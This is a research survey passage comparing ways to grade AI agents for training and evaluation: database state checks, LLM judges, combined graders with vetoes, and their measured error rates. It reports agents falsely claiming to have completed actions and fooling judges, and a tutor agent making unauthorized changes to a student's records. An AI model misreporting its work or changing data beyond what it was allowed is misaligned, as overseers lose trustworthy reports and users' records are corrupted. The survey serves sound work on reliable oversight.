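A judge that reads only a record can miss what the record doesn't show. For example, when an agent exports a presentation to the desktop as an image, screenshots of the presentation program may not show whether the file exists or what it contains (Shi, Wu and colleagues, *Interactive Reward Agent*, 2026). Some judges can therefore use tools to gather evidence. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this type of judge as one that runs explicit checks and uses the results to reach its verdict.

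The judge built by Shi and colleagues first proposes conditions that should hold if the agent succeeded. For each one, it inspects files and settings or operates the program until it has enough evidence, and it marks the condition as met only if the evidence is explicit. The reward is the fraction of conditions met. When a reward above 0.8 counted as success, the judge's verdicts were right on 86.9% of 321 desktop rollouts. Under that threshold, an agent can miss one condition and still pass only if there are at least six conditions.

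Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trained a judge to decide what to check and when to stop. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and a second model, the probe, operates the software to settle the unresolved ones. If a task requires notes on every slide, the judge can stop as soon as it finds one slide without notes, because that establishes failure. On desktop tasks, the trained judge agreed with the tasks' own checking programs 74.1% of the time without the probe and 82.0% with up to two rounds of probing.

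The judge gets only one chance to inspect each rollout. Repeating the agent's actions may not lead to the same state, screenshots don't show everything, and the probe's clicks change the program. The method also depends on state checks, because the judge learned from correct verdicts supplied by checking programs. After training, the judge could also grade mobile and web tasks it had not trained on, though less accurately.

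Using the judge as a training reward brought a small gain. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 desktop tasks at least once in four attempts. After training, it solved 132, while an agent trained with a judge that saw only screenshots solved 127.

Live access seems to help a judge less on database tasks. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the same models as judges with and without tools, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 64.5 to 77.3 on average and GPT-5 mini from 59.0 to 72.4. On tasks in the database system PostgreSQL, they gained only 6.4 and 1.8 points, probably because the transcript already contains the agent's queries and their results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.2 on those tasks without tools, slightly higher than either of the other two models with tools. A developer who can give a judge access to the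 database could often run a state check on it instead, so probing is most useful when the evidence is in files, settings and screens. Judges that gather evidence can still be misled. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) overturned up to 40% of such judges' correct verdicts with one false note about an earlier review.

### Inferring the final state

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* proposes Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a method from PayPal for inferring the final state from the transcript. The PayPal researchers wanted to avoid the kind of work that went into AppWorld, which took 14 months and required about 60,000 lines of code for the simulated apps and 40,000 for the benchmark.

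In place of a database, someone writes a scenario, which contains:

- the user's goal and the facts the user knows;
- the starting data;
- the expected final state;
- the expected behaviour of the agent.

The researchers wrote 208 scenarios about shopping and account management and kept 51 of them for testing.

Language models simulate everything around the agent, with one acting as the customer and others as the tools. If the agent calls an account tool to add $200 to a balance, the model simulating that tool returns structured data, as a real service would. After each call, another model, the state tracker, rereads the whole interaction and infers what the database would now contain. It records a change only if the tool's reply reports success. Later tool replies draw on this inferred state.

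At the end of a run, a judge compares the inferred state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent achieved the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer caused the failure. In the standard set-up, the customer caused the failure in 3.55% of runs. These would have counted as the agent's failures under a plain database comparison. A second judge looks for facts that the simulated customer or tools invented.

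The paper reports that human–judge agreement "exceeds 90%". Two experts labelled 50 conversations, and both agreed with the judge on 94.7% of the labels for invented tool facts, 94.7% for invented customer facts, and 82.7% for whether the agent achieved the goal. The average of the three is 90.7%, which may be the basis for that claim, but the reward depends on the goal label, where agreement was lowest. Some of the disagreements on that label may be between the experts themselves, so the judge's average agreement with a single expert on it lies between about 83% and 91%. The paper does not separate false positives from false negatives. It is also unclear how the percentages were calculated, because no whole number of conversations out of 50 gives 82.7% or 94.7%.

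The second judge found invented facts from the simulated tools in 1.33% of runs and from the simulated customer in 0.67%. These rates are hard to rely on because they are lower than the 5.3% of cases in which that judge and the two experts did not all agree. They also depend on careful scenarios and a strong state tracker. The rate for tools rose to 3.61% when GPT-4o was the tracker, and removing facts from the scenarios also raised the rates. Three people checked 50 of the standard tracker's inferred states, and by majority vote 92% were correct. If final states are wrong equally often, about one reward in twelve is based on incorrect data.

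The choice of judge also affects the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the judge, with everything else unchanged, GPT-5's success rate as an agent fell from 85.8% to 75.8%, and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 65.6% to 53.8%. The five agents tested still ranked in the same order, which is reassuring for a benchmark. But training uses the verdict on each rollout, and here about one verdict in ten changed from success to failure.

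The researchers used the judge to select training examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on GPT-5's successful rollouts, which raised its success rate on the test scenarios from 65.6% to 77.3%. The improvement also appeared when Gemini was the judge. Training Qwen3-30B on its own successful rollouts raised the rate only to 67.1%. In both cases the model imitated rollouts that the judge had accepted, so the results do not show whether the judge would remain reliable under reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps adapting to its verdicts.

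Inferring the state gives up several advantages of reading it. The tracker works from text that includes the agent's messages, so a persuasive false claim could end up in the inferred state. The tracker is also likely to miss side effects, since it would record something like AppWorld's payment notification only if a model inferred it. Real tools also enforce rules consistently. A shop's code can block a second return on the same order every time, while a simulated tool might allow it and so train the agent on behavior the real shop would reject.

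The paper uses "verifiable" to mean that people can inspect the scenario and the inferred state, which is a weaker sense than the deterministic check in *Tulu 3*. The method saves a team from building the software, but someone still has to write the expected final state. It is most useful for tools still in development, because the team can collect rollouts before the real code exists.

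## The case for using both

A state check and a model judge often misgrade different rollouts. A state check can't detect from the final database that an agent filed Mei Davis's return without her confirmation, and a careless judge may believe an agent that says it filed the return but didn't. A grader that requires approval from both would reject either rollout.

Suppose that each grader rewards 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and that their mistakes are independent. If a reward requires both approvals, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of failures are rewarded. But only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of successes are rewarded, so the false-negative rate rises to 19%. If one approval is enough, the false-negative rate falls to 1% and the false-positive rate rises to 9.75%. Real graders' mistakes overlap, because an ambiguous instruction can mislead both the judge and whoever wrote the check, so the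 real reductions in error are smaller.

Two research projects have trained agents with more elaborate combinations. In Agent World Model, the judge decides the reward, but its input includes what changed in the database. In State-Verified Reinforcement Learning, the state check can cancel the whole reward, even if a judge rates the agent's work highly.

### A judge that sees what changed

Wang, Xu and colleagues generated the 1,000 small applications in Agent World Model, and people wrote almost none of it. GPT-5 started from the names of 100 popular websites and invented scenarios, such as a music service or a veterinary practice, with ten tasks for each. It then designed a database in SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, and filled it with sample records. Finally, it wrote the tools, about 35 per application, in roughly 2,000 lines of code.

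GPT-5 also wrote a checking function for every task. In an imitation of Spotify, one task is to find the song "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and save it to the playlist "Driving Vibes". The function compares the playlist's contents in the databases from before and after the rollout. It returns the number of tracks before and after, every added track, and whether the right song was added.

Like AppWorld's tests, the function covers less than a full state diff. It would not reveal that the agent had deleted another playlist.

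The judge, also GPT-5, receives the task, the transcript, the checking code with its results, and written criteria for interpreting them. It then chooses one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent carried out every step and the database confirms it | 1.0 |
| Partially Completed | The agent made some progress, or the database shows unfinished work | 0.1 |
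| Agent Error | The agent made a mistake or failed to follow the instruction | 0 |
| Environment Error | The software failed on a valid request | 0 |

A badly formed tool call ends the rollout at once with a reward of −1.

"Completed" is supposed to require confirmation from the database, but the judge's instructions also say not to rely fully on the check's results, which "may be empty, erroneous, or inaccurate." The judge can therefore overrule the check whether it passes or fails.

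Wang, Xu and colleagues give an example of each grader correcting the other. In one rollout, an agent had to create a routine and hit a software fault. The database did not change, so a check that expected a new record would have reported a failure. The transcript showed that the requested result was in place anyway, and the judge accepted it. In another rollout, an error message led the agent to create a duplicate of an existing event and add a session to the duplicate. Its tool calls succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the check showed that the original event had not changed.

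The policy can be penalized for a software failure even when the verdict is Environment Error, because that verdict earns 0, just like Agent Error. In a group with some successes, GRPO then discourages whatever the agent did before the software failed. Pu and colleagues avoided this by removing such rollouts from the group.

### Three rewards compared

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters under three rewards. In the code-only runs, a program gave a reward of 1 or 0 based on the database changes and the agent's final answer. In the judge-only runs, the judge was given the transcript without the results of that check. The remaining runs used the combined grader.

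They then tested the models on three benchmarks whose tasks were not used in training. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real services for maps, financial data and web search. Because these benchmarks have their own graders, a model that had only learned to exploit the training reward would be unlikely to score well. The τ²-bench figures are success rates on a single attempt.

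| Benchmark | Parameters | Untrained | Judge only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.92 | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| BFCLv3 | 8 billion | 53.83 | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
| BFCLv3 | 14 billion | 61.25 | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.83 | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
| τ²-bench | 8 billion | 26.44 | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| τ²-bench | 14 billion | 36.69 | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |
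| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.15 | 6.70 |
| MCP-Universe | 8 billion | 6.70 | 10.62 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| MCP-Universe | 14 billion | 8.38 | 10.62 | 8.38 | 12.29 |

Agents trained with the combined grader scored highest in eight of the nine comparisons and tied with those trained with the judge alone in the other. They also did best on τ²-bench when given four attempts at each task. Only the combined grader produced agents that beat the untrained model every time, by an average of 6.2 points.

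Training with either grader alone helped very little. Judge-only training raised five of the nine scores, left one unchanged and lowered three, for an average gain of 0.4 points. Code-only training raised four, left two unchanged and lowered three, for an average gain of 0.5 points. On τ²-bench, both methods made the largest model clearly worse than before training.

Wang, Xu and colleagues write that judge-only training performed worst and that code-only training improved on it. But in their results, code-only training scored higher in only three of the nine comparisons (the two smaller models on BFCLv3 and the middle one on τ²-bench). Judge-only training scored higher in the other six. On these results, neither grader is clearly better on its own.

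Some of the combined grader's leads are also small. The MCP-Universe scores are consistent with a set of 179 tasks, so one task would be worth 0.56 points. The combined grader tied with the judge there when training the smallest model, and beat it by one task with the middle model and three with the largest. The evidence is stronger on BFCLv3 and τ²-bench, where its lead over the next-best reward ranges from 3.9 to 8.8 points. Each setting has only one result, with no measure of how much it would change if the training were repeated.

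The code-only reward had no partial credit, which further complicates the comparison with code-only training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group where no rollout completes the task, a reward of 0.1 affects the advantages as much as a reward of 1 would. Such groups were common, since between 24% and 28% of the training tasks went unsolved throughout training, depending on the model. Some of the combined grader's lead over the code may therefore come from partial credit rather than from the judge's better verdicts.

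### Repairing the check instead

The code in this comparison was also unusually poor. Wang, Xu and colleagues had two models inspect 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74% of them and judged 14.0% of the tasks impossible to complete. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 83% and 11.5%. About 4% of training rollouts hit a runtime error.

The system that generated the applications repaired code only when it crashed, so a checking function that ran without errors but looked for the wrong change would have gone unnoticed. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, tested and revised τ-bench's tasks by hand. The code-only result shows how untested, machine-written checks perform. A judge might add much less to a state check that people had written and tested. Still, nobody is likely to test 10,000 generated tasks by hand, so the result matters for anyone who trains agents at this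 scale.

Other work confirms that faulty environments hold back training. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined machine-written web environments and found that only 48.6% of their tasks had a working solution of limited length. It also found that agents learned more from verified environments than from raw ones, even when both gave a reward only at the end of a task.

Several of the Agent World Model researchers have since moved the judge out of the training reward. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use judges to correct each task's checking program before training starts. Agents built on several different models make six attempts at each new task. The checking program, a judge that reads the record, and a judge that can inspect the environment then each grade every attempt. If they disagree on any attempt, the model that wrote the program gets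 the evidence and has to revise its work. These disagreements led to an average of 1.09 revisions per task.

The program must also reject the starting data, since a check that passes before the agent has acted is useless. As a further test, the researchers tell the inspecting judge the opposite of the program's verdict, and they keep the task only if the judge looks again and still agrees with the program. During reinforcement learning, the program alone assigns the reward.

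To measure how much each step contributed, Wang, Wu and colleagues built sets of tasks that each left out one step, then fine-tuned a small model on example solutions from each set. The untrained model averaged 22.25% over four test sets. Training on fully checked tasks raised this to 31.86%, but without the agreement step the average was 22.56%. Excluding the one test set that came from the same generator as the training tasks, the averages were 29.5% untrained, 35.3% with every step and 28.8% without the agreement step.

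This suggests that a judge can be very useful for finding faults in a check. However, the model in this test learned by imitation, not from rewards. The researchers did not compare the corrected programs with a combined grader during reinforcement learning, so a judge might still help once the check is sound.

### A state check with a veto

The judge has much less influence in State-Verified Reinforcement Learning. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for AI tutors that keep records on a student across lessons. The records include course files, reminders, a log of learning events, and a profile of what the student has mastered.

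An AI tutor can teach well and still damage a student's records. In one test, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout to check her understanding. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, saved an accurate handout and then logged a learning event, which made the software update her profile even though she had submitted no work. Later lessons would have relied on the updated profile.

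The system takes a snapshot of the stored data before the rollout, after every tool call and at the end. It can therefore catch a change that the agent later reverses, which a comparison of only the first and last snapshots would miss. The reward is

R = (1 − C)(0.35T + 0.35P + 0.30J)

- T, the tool-effect score, is the share of required results that the agent achieved, such as reading a source file, writing the requested document or editing a reminder correctly.
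- P, the workflow score, is the share of procedural rules that it followed, such as asking for missing information before drafting a plan.
- J is a model judge's score for the quality of the teaching, from 0 to 1.
- C is 1 if any snapshot shows a critical violation, and 0 otherwise.

Critical violations include editing a protected file, changing a reminder without permission, logging the same attempt twice, and raising a student's mastery level without evidence. Logging a legitimate event automatically updates part of the profile, so the checking program first calculates what that update should have changed. It then attributes only the remaining differences to the agent.

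The judge rates correctness, completeness, use of the source material and clarity from 0 to 4, with weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. It receives the conversation, the saved files, the final records and the tool results, and it must cite specific items as evidence. Unlike the judge in Agent World Model, it does not receive the checking program's findings. If the program finds a critical violation, the system skips the judge because the reward is already 0.

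One of the test tasks shows how the terms combine. A student wants a three-day plan for reviewing statistical charts, saved to a file, and says she doesn't want reminders. She leaves out her goal and how much time she has each day, and the tutor is supposed to ask for both before writing the plan.

Suppose one agent asks about her goal, forgets to ask about time, and saves a plan that would take too long (the scores here are invented). It has produced the required file, so T = 1. It follows three of four procedural rules, so P = 0.75. The judge gives 4 for correctness, 2 for completeness, 3 for use of sources and 4 for clarity:

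J = (0.50 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 4) ÷ 4 = 0.84

There is no critical violation, so

R = 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.84 = 0.86

A second agent asks both questions and saves an excellent plan, but it also schedules a forbidden reminder. The reminder makes C = 1, so the reward is 0 even if T, P and J would all have been 1.

Neither agent completed the task properly, but the first gets almost full reward. The formula treats an incomplete job as a partial success and an unauthorised change as a total failure, because the student can ask for a better plan but may never notice a false entry in her records.

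### What the tutor learned

Wang, Su and colleagues tested the model on 60 tasks, with three trials of each. Before training, it passed a separate content assessment in 169 of the 180 trials, but 77 of those 169 failed on state or workflow. The model would have learned little from a reward based on content alone. If it had a 94% chance of passing on each task, a pass-or-fail judge would give all eight attempts the same score in about 60% of groups of eight.

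They then trained the model by GRPO for 250 updates, each with eight rollouts of four tasks.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the content assessment | 169 of 180 | 168 of 179 |
| Failed a required state check | 63 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Caused a forbidden side effect | 84 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Met every requirement | 92 of 180 | 145 of 180 |
| Met every requirement, weighted by task category | 51.47% | 80.74% |

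The weighted gain is 29.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 21.8 to 36.6. Nearly all of the gain came from better handling of the records, since the content results barely changed.

The model improved most on tasks where it had to leave the records unchanged. Its successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 trials on requests for an explanation, and from 3 to 15 out of 15 on tasks that called for existing exercises instead of new ones. It also learned to ask for missing information before writing a plan, which raised its successes on planning tasks from 0 to 16 out of 21.

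Training did not improve the tutor's results on tasks that required a careful change to the records. When the tutor had to diagnose a student's mistake and update her profile to match, it succeeded in 12 of 30 trials both before and after training. In one failure, it correctly explained why a Python program had miscounted duplicates, then edited the profile without first reading the student's earlier records. Successes fell from 6 of 6 trials to 4 of 6 on both requested profile updates and scheduling tasks, though each of these categories contains only two tasks.

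Wang, Su and colleagues suggest that a single score for the whole rollout teaches restraint more easily than it teaches selective editing. The formula also encourages caution. An agent that omits a required update loses part of T and perhaps part of P, while one that makes a forbidden update loses the whole score, so doing nothing is usually safer when the agent is unsure.

The training and test tasks use the same tools, categories and style of checking, although people wrote the test tasks separately. The training taught the model to handle this kind of record, and its scores on eight outside benchmarks of reasoning, instruction-following and tool use did not change significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

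The results do not show how much the veto contributed. Wang, Su and colleagues trained only with the full formula, so it cannot be compared with a version that leaves out the veto, the judge or the partial scores.

### Does the veto itself help?

The closest tests of using both come from training on reasoning problems, where a program checks the answer and a second reward depends on the quality of the steps. In *H²R* (2026), a correct mathematical answer earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of the reasoning, and a wrong answer earns nothing, even if the reasoning is good.

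The trained model answered 45.65% of the test problems correctly with the veto, 41.30% with a softer rule that gave wrong answers some credit for their reasoning, and 39.13% with neither. Reasoning needed four points to earn the full bonus. The share of wrong answers whose reasoning scored at least three was 0% with the veto, 18.7% with the softer rule, and 34.2% with neither.

The direction of the effect makes sense, but the difference in accuracy may amount to only a few problems. The three percentages are exactly what 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46 would give. *VeriGate* (2026) adds some support. Its main method uses the answer check as a gate that keeps the reward for correctness separate from the reward for individual steps, which worked better than adding the two at a fixed weight.

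A veto can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from, because if every rollout in a group triggers it, they all get the same reward. Verma therefore recommends a gradual version, which multiplies the reward for good behaviour by f × σ(f), where f measures correctness from 0 to 1 and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong result, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a fully correct one. This still gives no signal on a task so hard that correctness is almost always zero.

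The tutoring model probably avoided the problem because it caused a forbidden side effect in only 47% of trials before training, so many groups would have contained both clean and vetoed rollouts.

A veto is also easier to use in mathematics, because a problem usually has one right answer. A veto on database changes requires a correct list of forbidden changes. If the list includes a change the task requires, every correct rollout gets 0 and the policy learns to avoid the right action.

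### Which grader can overrule the other

The two designs leave different errors uncorrected:

| Problem | Agent World Model | State-Verified Reinforcement Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The check wrongly reports a failure | The judge can still award 1.0 | If the check reports a critical violation, the reward is 0 and the judge cannot restore it |
| The check misses an unwanted change | The judge can refuse the reward if the transcript shows the change | The judge can withhold at most 0.30 |
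| The agent claims an action it never took | The check can expose the claim, but the judge may still believe the agent | T falls, whatever the agent writes |
| The records are correct but the content is poor | The judge can refuse the reward | The agent still gets 0.70 if T and P are 1 |

Agent World Model's approach suits cases where the check often rejects good work, provided the judge is reliable enough to make the final decision. Its judge can give different verdicts on the same rollout, even when it is given the check's results. A veto suits rules that a program can test reliably and that matter more than the quality of the work, such as a ban on editing a protected file.

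The weight of 0.30 limits the judge's influence less than it appears to, because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Suppose all eight rollouts have perfect scores for T and P and no violations, and the judge gives four of them full marks and the other four one point less for clarity. The rewards are 1.0000 and 0.9925, but after GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94. Once the policy has learned to satisfy the check, even the smallest differences in the judge's scores can therefore determine the whole update.

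A developer can also choose the grader task by task. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes using a state check alone for its customer-service model where a working test system exists. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it reproduces the reference end state. Where no test system exists, a language model plays the customer, simulates the tools and judges whether the agent resolved the request. A simple program then sets the judge's score to 0 if the agent made the same tool call twice in a row. This rule needs no database, but it cannot detect a wrong change to the data.

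*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives both graders a veto in a benchmark of 50 simulated banking tasks. A program checks the recorded actions and data, and a model judges whether the agent met a list of requirements. In tasks without a simulated colleague, a failed check can override the judge and fail the related requirement. In all tasks, the agent gets no reward if it fails a mandatory requirement, and full reward only if it meets every scored requirement.

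One task involves selling a truck, repaying the loan on it and arranging for the bank to release the title. Rupawalla constructed an attempt in which the agent passed all the program's checks but claimed that the bank had signed the release and shipped the title, when the agent could only have requested this. The attempt failed the requirement on reporting the title's status, so it could not get full reward. Under the tutoring formula, the same false statement could have lowered the reward by at most 0.30.

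Requiring approval from both graders makes false positives rarer, but it can also reject more good work. These mistaken rejections matter more in training, where the policy learns from each grade before anyone has looked at it, than in a benchmark, where people can review surprising failures.

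## How often each grader is wrong

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, April 2025) was the first broad comparison of graders with human experts. It collected 1,302 rollouts in which four language models attempted tasks on websites, such as buying a product, posting on a forum or updating a schedule in ServiceNow. Six experts reviewed the rollouts and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. The tasks came from five existing benchmarks, so the researchers could compare the experts' labels with the verdicts of both the benchmarks' official rules and twelve model judges.

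### Opposite errors on the same rollouts

The official rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, GPT-4o reading a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. These figures come from a test set of 1,106 rollouts, and the published percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
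| Successes rewarded | 165 | 245 |
| Failures rewarded (false positives) | 32 | 106 |
| Successes rejected (false negatives) | 130 | 50 |
| Failures rejected | 779 | 705 |
| Total errors | 162 | 156 |

The two graders made almost the same number of mistakes, but the rules rejected more of the real successes (44%, against 17% for the judge) and the judge rewarded more of the failures (13%, against 4% for the rules).

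The rules check more than state. In two of the benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena, they may compare the agent's answer with a fixed text, run a small program on the page, query an image or match the final web address. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule marked this wrong because it wasn't the name alone. A comparison of two databases can't make that mistake, so the rules' recall of 55.9% is a poor estimate of what a state check would achieve. The rules did far better on the basic ServiceNow tasks, where they rewarded 34 of 37 successes and no failures. The GPT-4o judge did about as well, rewarding 35 of the successes and two failures.

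The judge also overestimated some agents' success rates more than others'. On WebArena, an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL had a success rate of 33.3% according to the experts and 52.6% according to the judge. For the agent based on GPT-4o, the figures were 42.3% and 50.0%. The judge's scores therefore put the two agents in the wrong order, as did scores from the official rules.

Many of the judge's false positives came from accepting the agent's own account of what it had done. In one rollout, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and passed the rollout. In another, the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the cart, but the judge counted this as a purchase.

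### Newer judges reject more

These judges were early-2025 models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) repeated the test with newer models on 292 of the same rollouts. Their precision was 77–89%, but their recall was only 35–65%, so they rejected between a third and two-thirds of the successes, erring in the same direction as the official rules. They had no screenshots and only part of the final page's text, which may explain some of the rejections.

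Rosset and colleagues found the same shift when they put a stronger model into two existing judges without changing the prompts. They used 140 rollouts labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. One of the two judges, WebVoyager's, receives the screenshots and the final answer but not the agent's actions.

| Judge | Model | False-positive rate, own set | False-negative rate, own set | False-positive rate, outside set | False-negative rate, outside set |
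|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Rosset and colleagues' judge | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

Every upgrade made false positives rarer and false negatives more common. Rosset and colleagues' own judge has by far the lowest false-positive rates. They credit its design, because the other two judges still had higher rates when given the same model.

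The design also changes how the judge looks at screenshots. A long rollout may have dozens. A model that gets them all at once can overlook the one that matters, and a model that gets only the last few may never see it. The new judge scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each criterion separately. If the task is to find the face wash that a men's magazine recommends and buy it on Amazon, the magazine page is evidence for the first step and the Amazon pages are evidence for the rest.

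Early versions of the judge also produced false negatives, failing many rollouts over trifles such as an agent's unsupported remark that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. The human researcher added a general instruction to separate minor faults from critical ones, and broad rules like this produced large gains. Rosset and colleagues also had an AI agent develop the judge on its own. It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording case by case, and reached about 70% of the human researcher's quality in 5% of the time.

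The false-positive rate of 1% is probably an underestimate, because the researchers developed the judge on their own set of 140 rollouts. The outside set of 106 rollouts is the fairer test. The published rates imply that only about 17 of those rollouts succeeded. The judge accepted about 12 of the successes and about seven of the failures, so more than a third of its approvals were wrong even though its false-positive rate was only 8%.

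Recent evidence also shows lenient judges. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 rollouts from websites, phones, and Ubuntu and Windows desktops. The judges tended to be lenient, especially when the agent announced success after failing. On 284 hard rollouts, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges misclassify 9–24% of rollouts on phones, and it advises developers who use judges for rewards to control false positives in particular.

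Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict thus seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the evidence it receives. A developer can't assume that a judge is lenient because the judges of 2025 were, and has to measure its errors on rollouts from the agent it will grade.

A judge may also flag a real error but explain it incorrectly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), judges flagged errors step by step in 225 rollouts, 185 from τ-bench's retail tasks and the rest from data-science coding, and human annotators reviewed the flags. About 88% of the strongest judge's flags identified a real error, but only about 65% also explained it correctly. The annotators reviewed only these flags, so the study does not measure how many errors the judges missed.

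### An audit of desktop checks

The best evidence on how often programs misjudge the result of a task comes from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. Each task has a script that tests the outcome, for example by examining a file or a setting. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of the tasks and checked the scripts' results by hand.

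The scripts passed 55.9% of the rollouts, or about 202, and the researchers found no false positives among them. Two annotators then reviewed the rollouts that the scripts had marked as failed. One found 37 that had succeeded and the other found 35, with 34 in common. If those 34 are the only false negatives, the scripts had a precision of 100% and a recall of about 86%.

Cui and colleagues give three examples of valid work that the scripts rejected:

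- One task was to switch the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did it with typed commands instead of through the settings menu, and the script did not recognise the result.
- In another, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg", "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", among others, but not that name.
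- A third task asked for a new column in a table that already had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only at column C.

In the first two cases, the author had not thought of every way to do the task. The third case is less clear because the instruction did not say where the column should go, but many users would find the empty column C odd.

The lack of false positives is encouraging, but nobody had trained the agent against these scripts. The scripts could still have gaps like the one Abrich found in AppWorld's tests.

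The audit also changes how accurate model judges appear. Cui and colleagues built a judge called VAGEN, which reads the record of the rollout first and operates the software only if the record leaves doubt. Its precision was 79.2% when measured against the scripts and 94.0% against the human labels. About 50 of its roughly 240 approvals were wrong according to the scripts, but only about 14 were wrong according to the human labels. Researchers often score judges against a benchmark's own checks because those labels require no extra work, but this can make a judge seem too lenient when the check was too strict. Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagree with existing checks on about a quarter of desktop verdicts, and some of those disagreements probably come from errors in the checks.

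### Judging the same rollout five times

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same rollout, whereas a state check repeats its errors exactly. To measure how often verdicts differ, Wang, Xu and colleagues took 100 rollouts from the training of their 8-billion-parameter agent and had three models judge each one five times. As in training, the judges saw both the transcript and the results of the database comparison. A reward "flips" if at least one of a model's five verdicts on a rollout differs from the majority.

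| Judge | Rollouts with a flip | Pairs of verdicts that agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 88.1% |

The flip rate overstates the noise in training, where the judge normally grades each rollout once. A rollout counts as a flip if even one of its five verdicts differs from the rest. We can estimate from the two columns how many rollouts split four to one and how many split three to two. By that estimate, a single verdict differs from the majority about 3% of the time for GPT-5.1, 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7% for Qwen3.5.

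That is small next to the error rates above, which suggests that a good judge makes most of its mistakes consistently, so repeated judging would not remove them. The test had no human labels, so it measured how stable the verdicts were but not how many were correct. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used a different model, GPT-5, as the judge in their main training runs.

Letting a judge write its own criteria adds another source of variation. When Rosset and colleagues reran their judge with identical prompts, it wrote a different rubric each time, so its agreement with human labels changed noticeably.

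### Side effects

Judges are much worse at detecting side effects than at recognising success. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* found possible side effects in about 72 of the 1,106 test rollouts, or 6.5%. The GPT-4o judge caught 66 of them, but it flagged about 860 rollouts, more than three-quarters of the total. Its precision was 7.7%, barely better than flagging rollouts at random. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final screenshot, flagged about 230 rollouts and caught 32 of the 72, for a precision of 14.1%.

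The wording of the question may have contributed. The question covered unnecessary actions that "could lead to" side effects, so a judge reading it literally could say yes to almost any unnecessary click. But the same judges detected loops with a precision of around 80%, so they could follow a rollout's actions well enough to spot some faults.

Newer models are only modestly better at detecting side effects. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the judges that write out their answers had F1 scores of 27–34% for side effects, compared with a best of 21.4% in the original study. Kev-4B, a small specialised model, had the best F1 score for success but never rated a side effect as more likely than not, so it flagged none. These scores are rough because only 19 of the 292 rollouts contained a side effect, but none is high enough for the judge's verdicts to be used as a reward.

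Judges do better when they have a specific fault to look for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with the majority view of three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. Agreement was strong on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment or exhausted its resources. It was weaker on whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that requires tracking every action across a long log.

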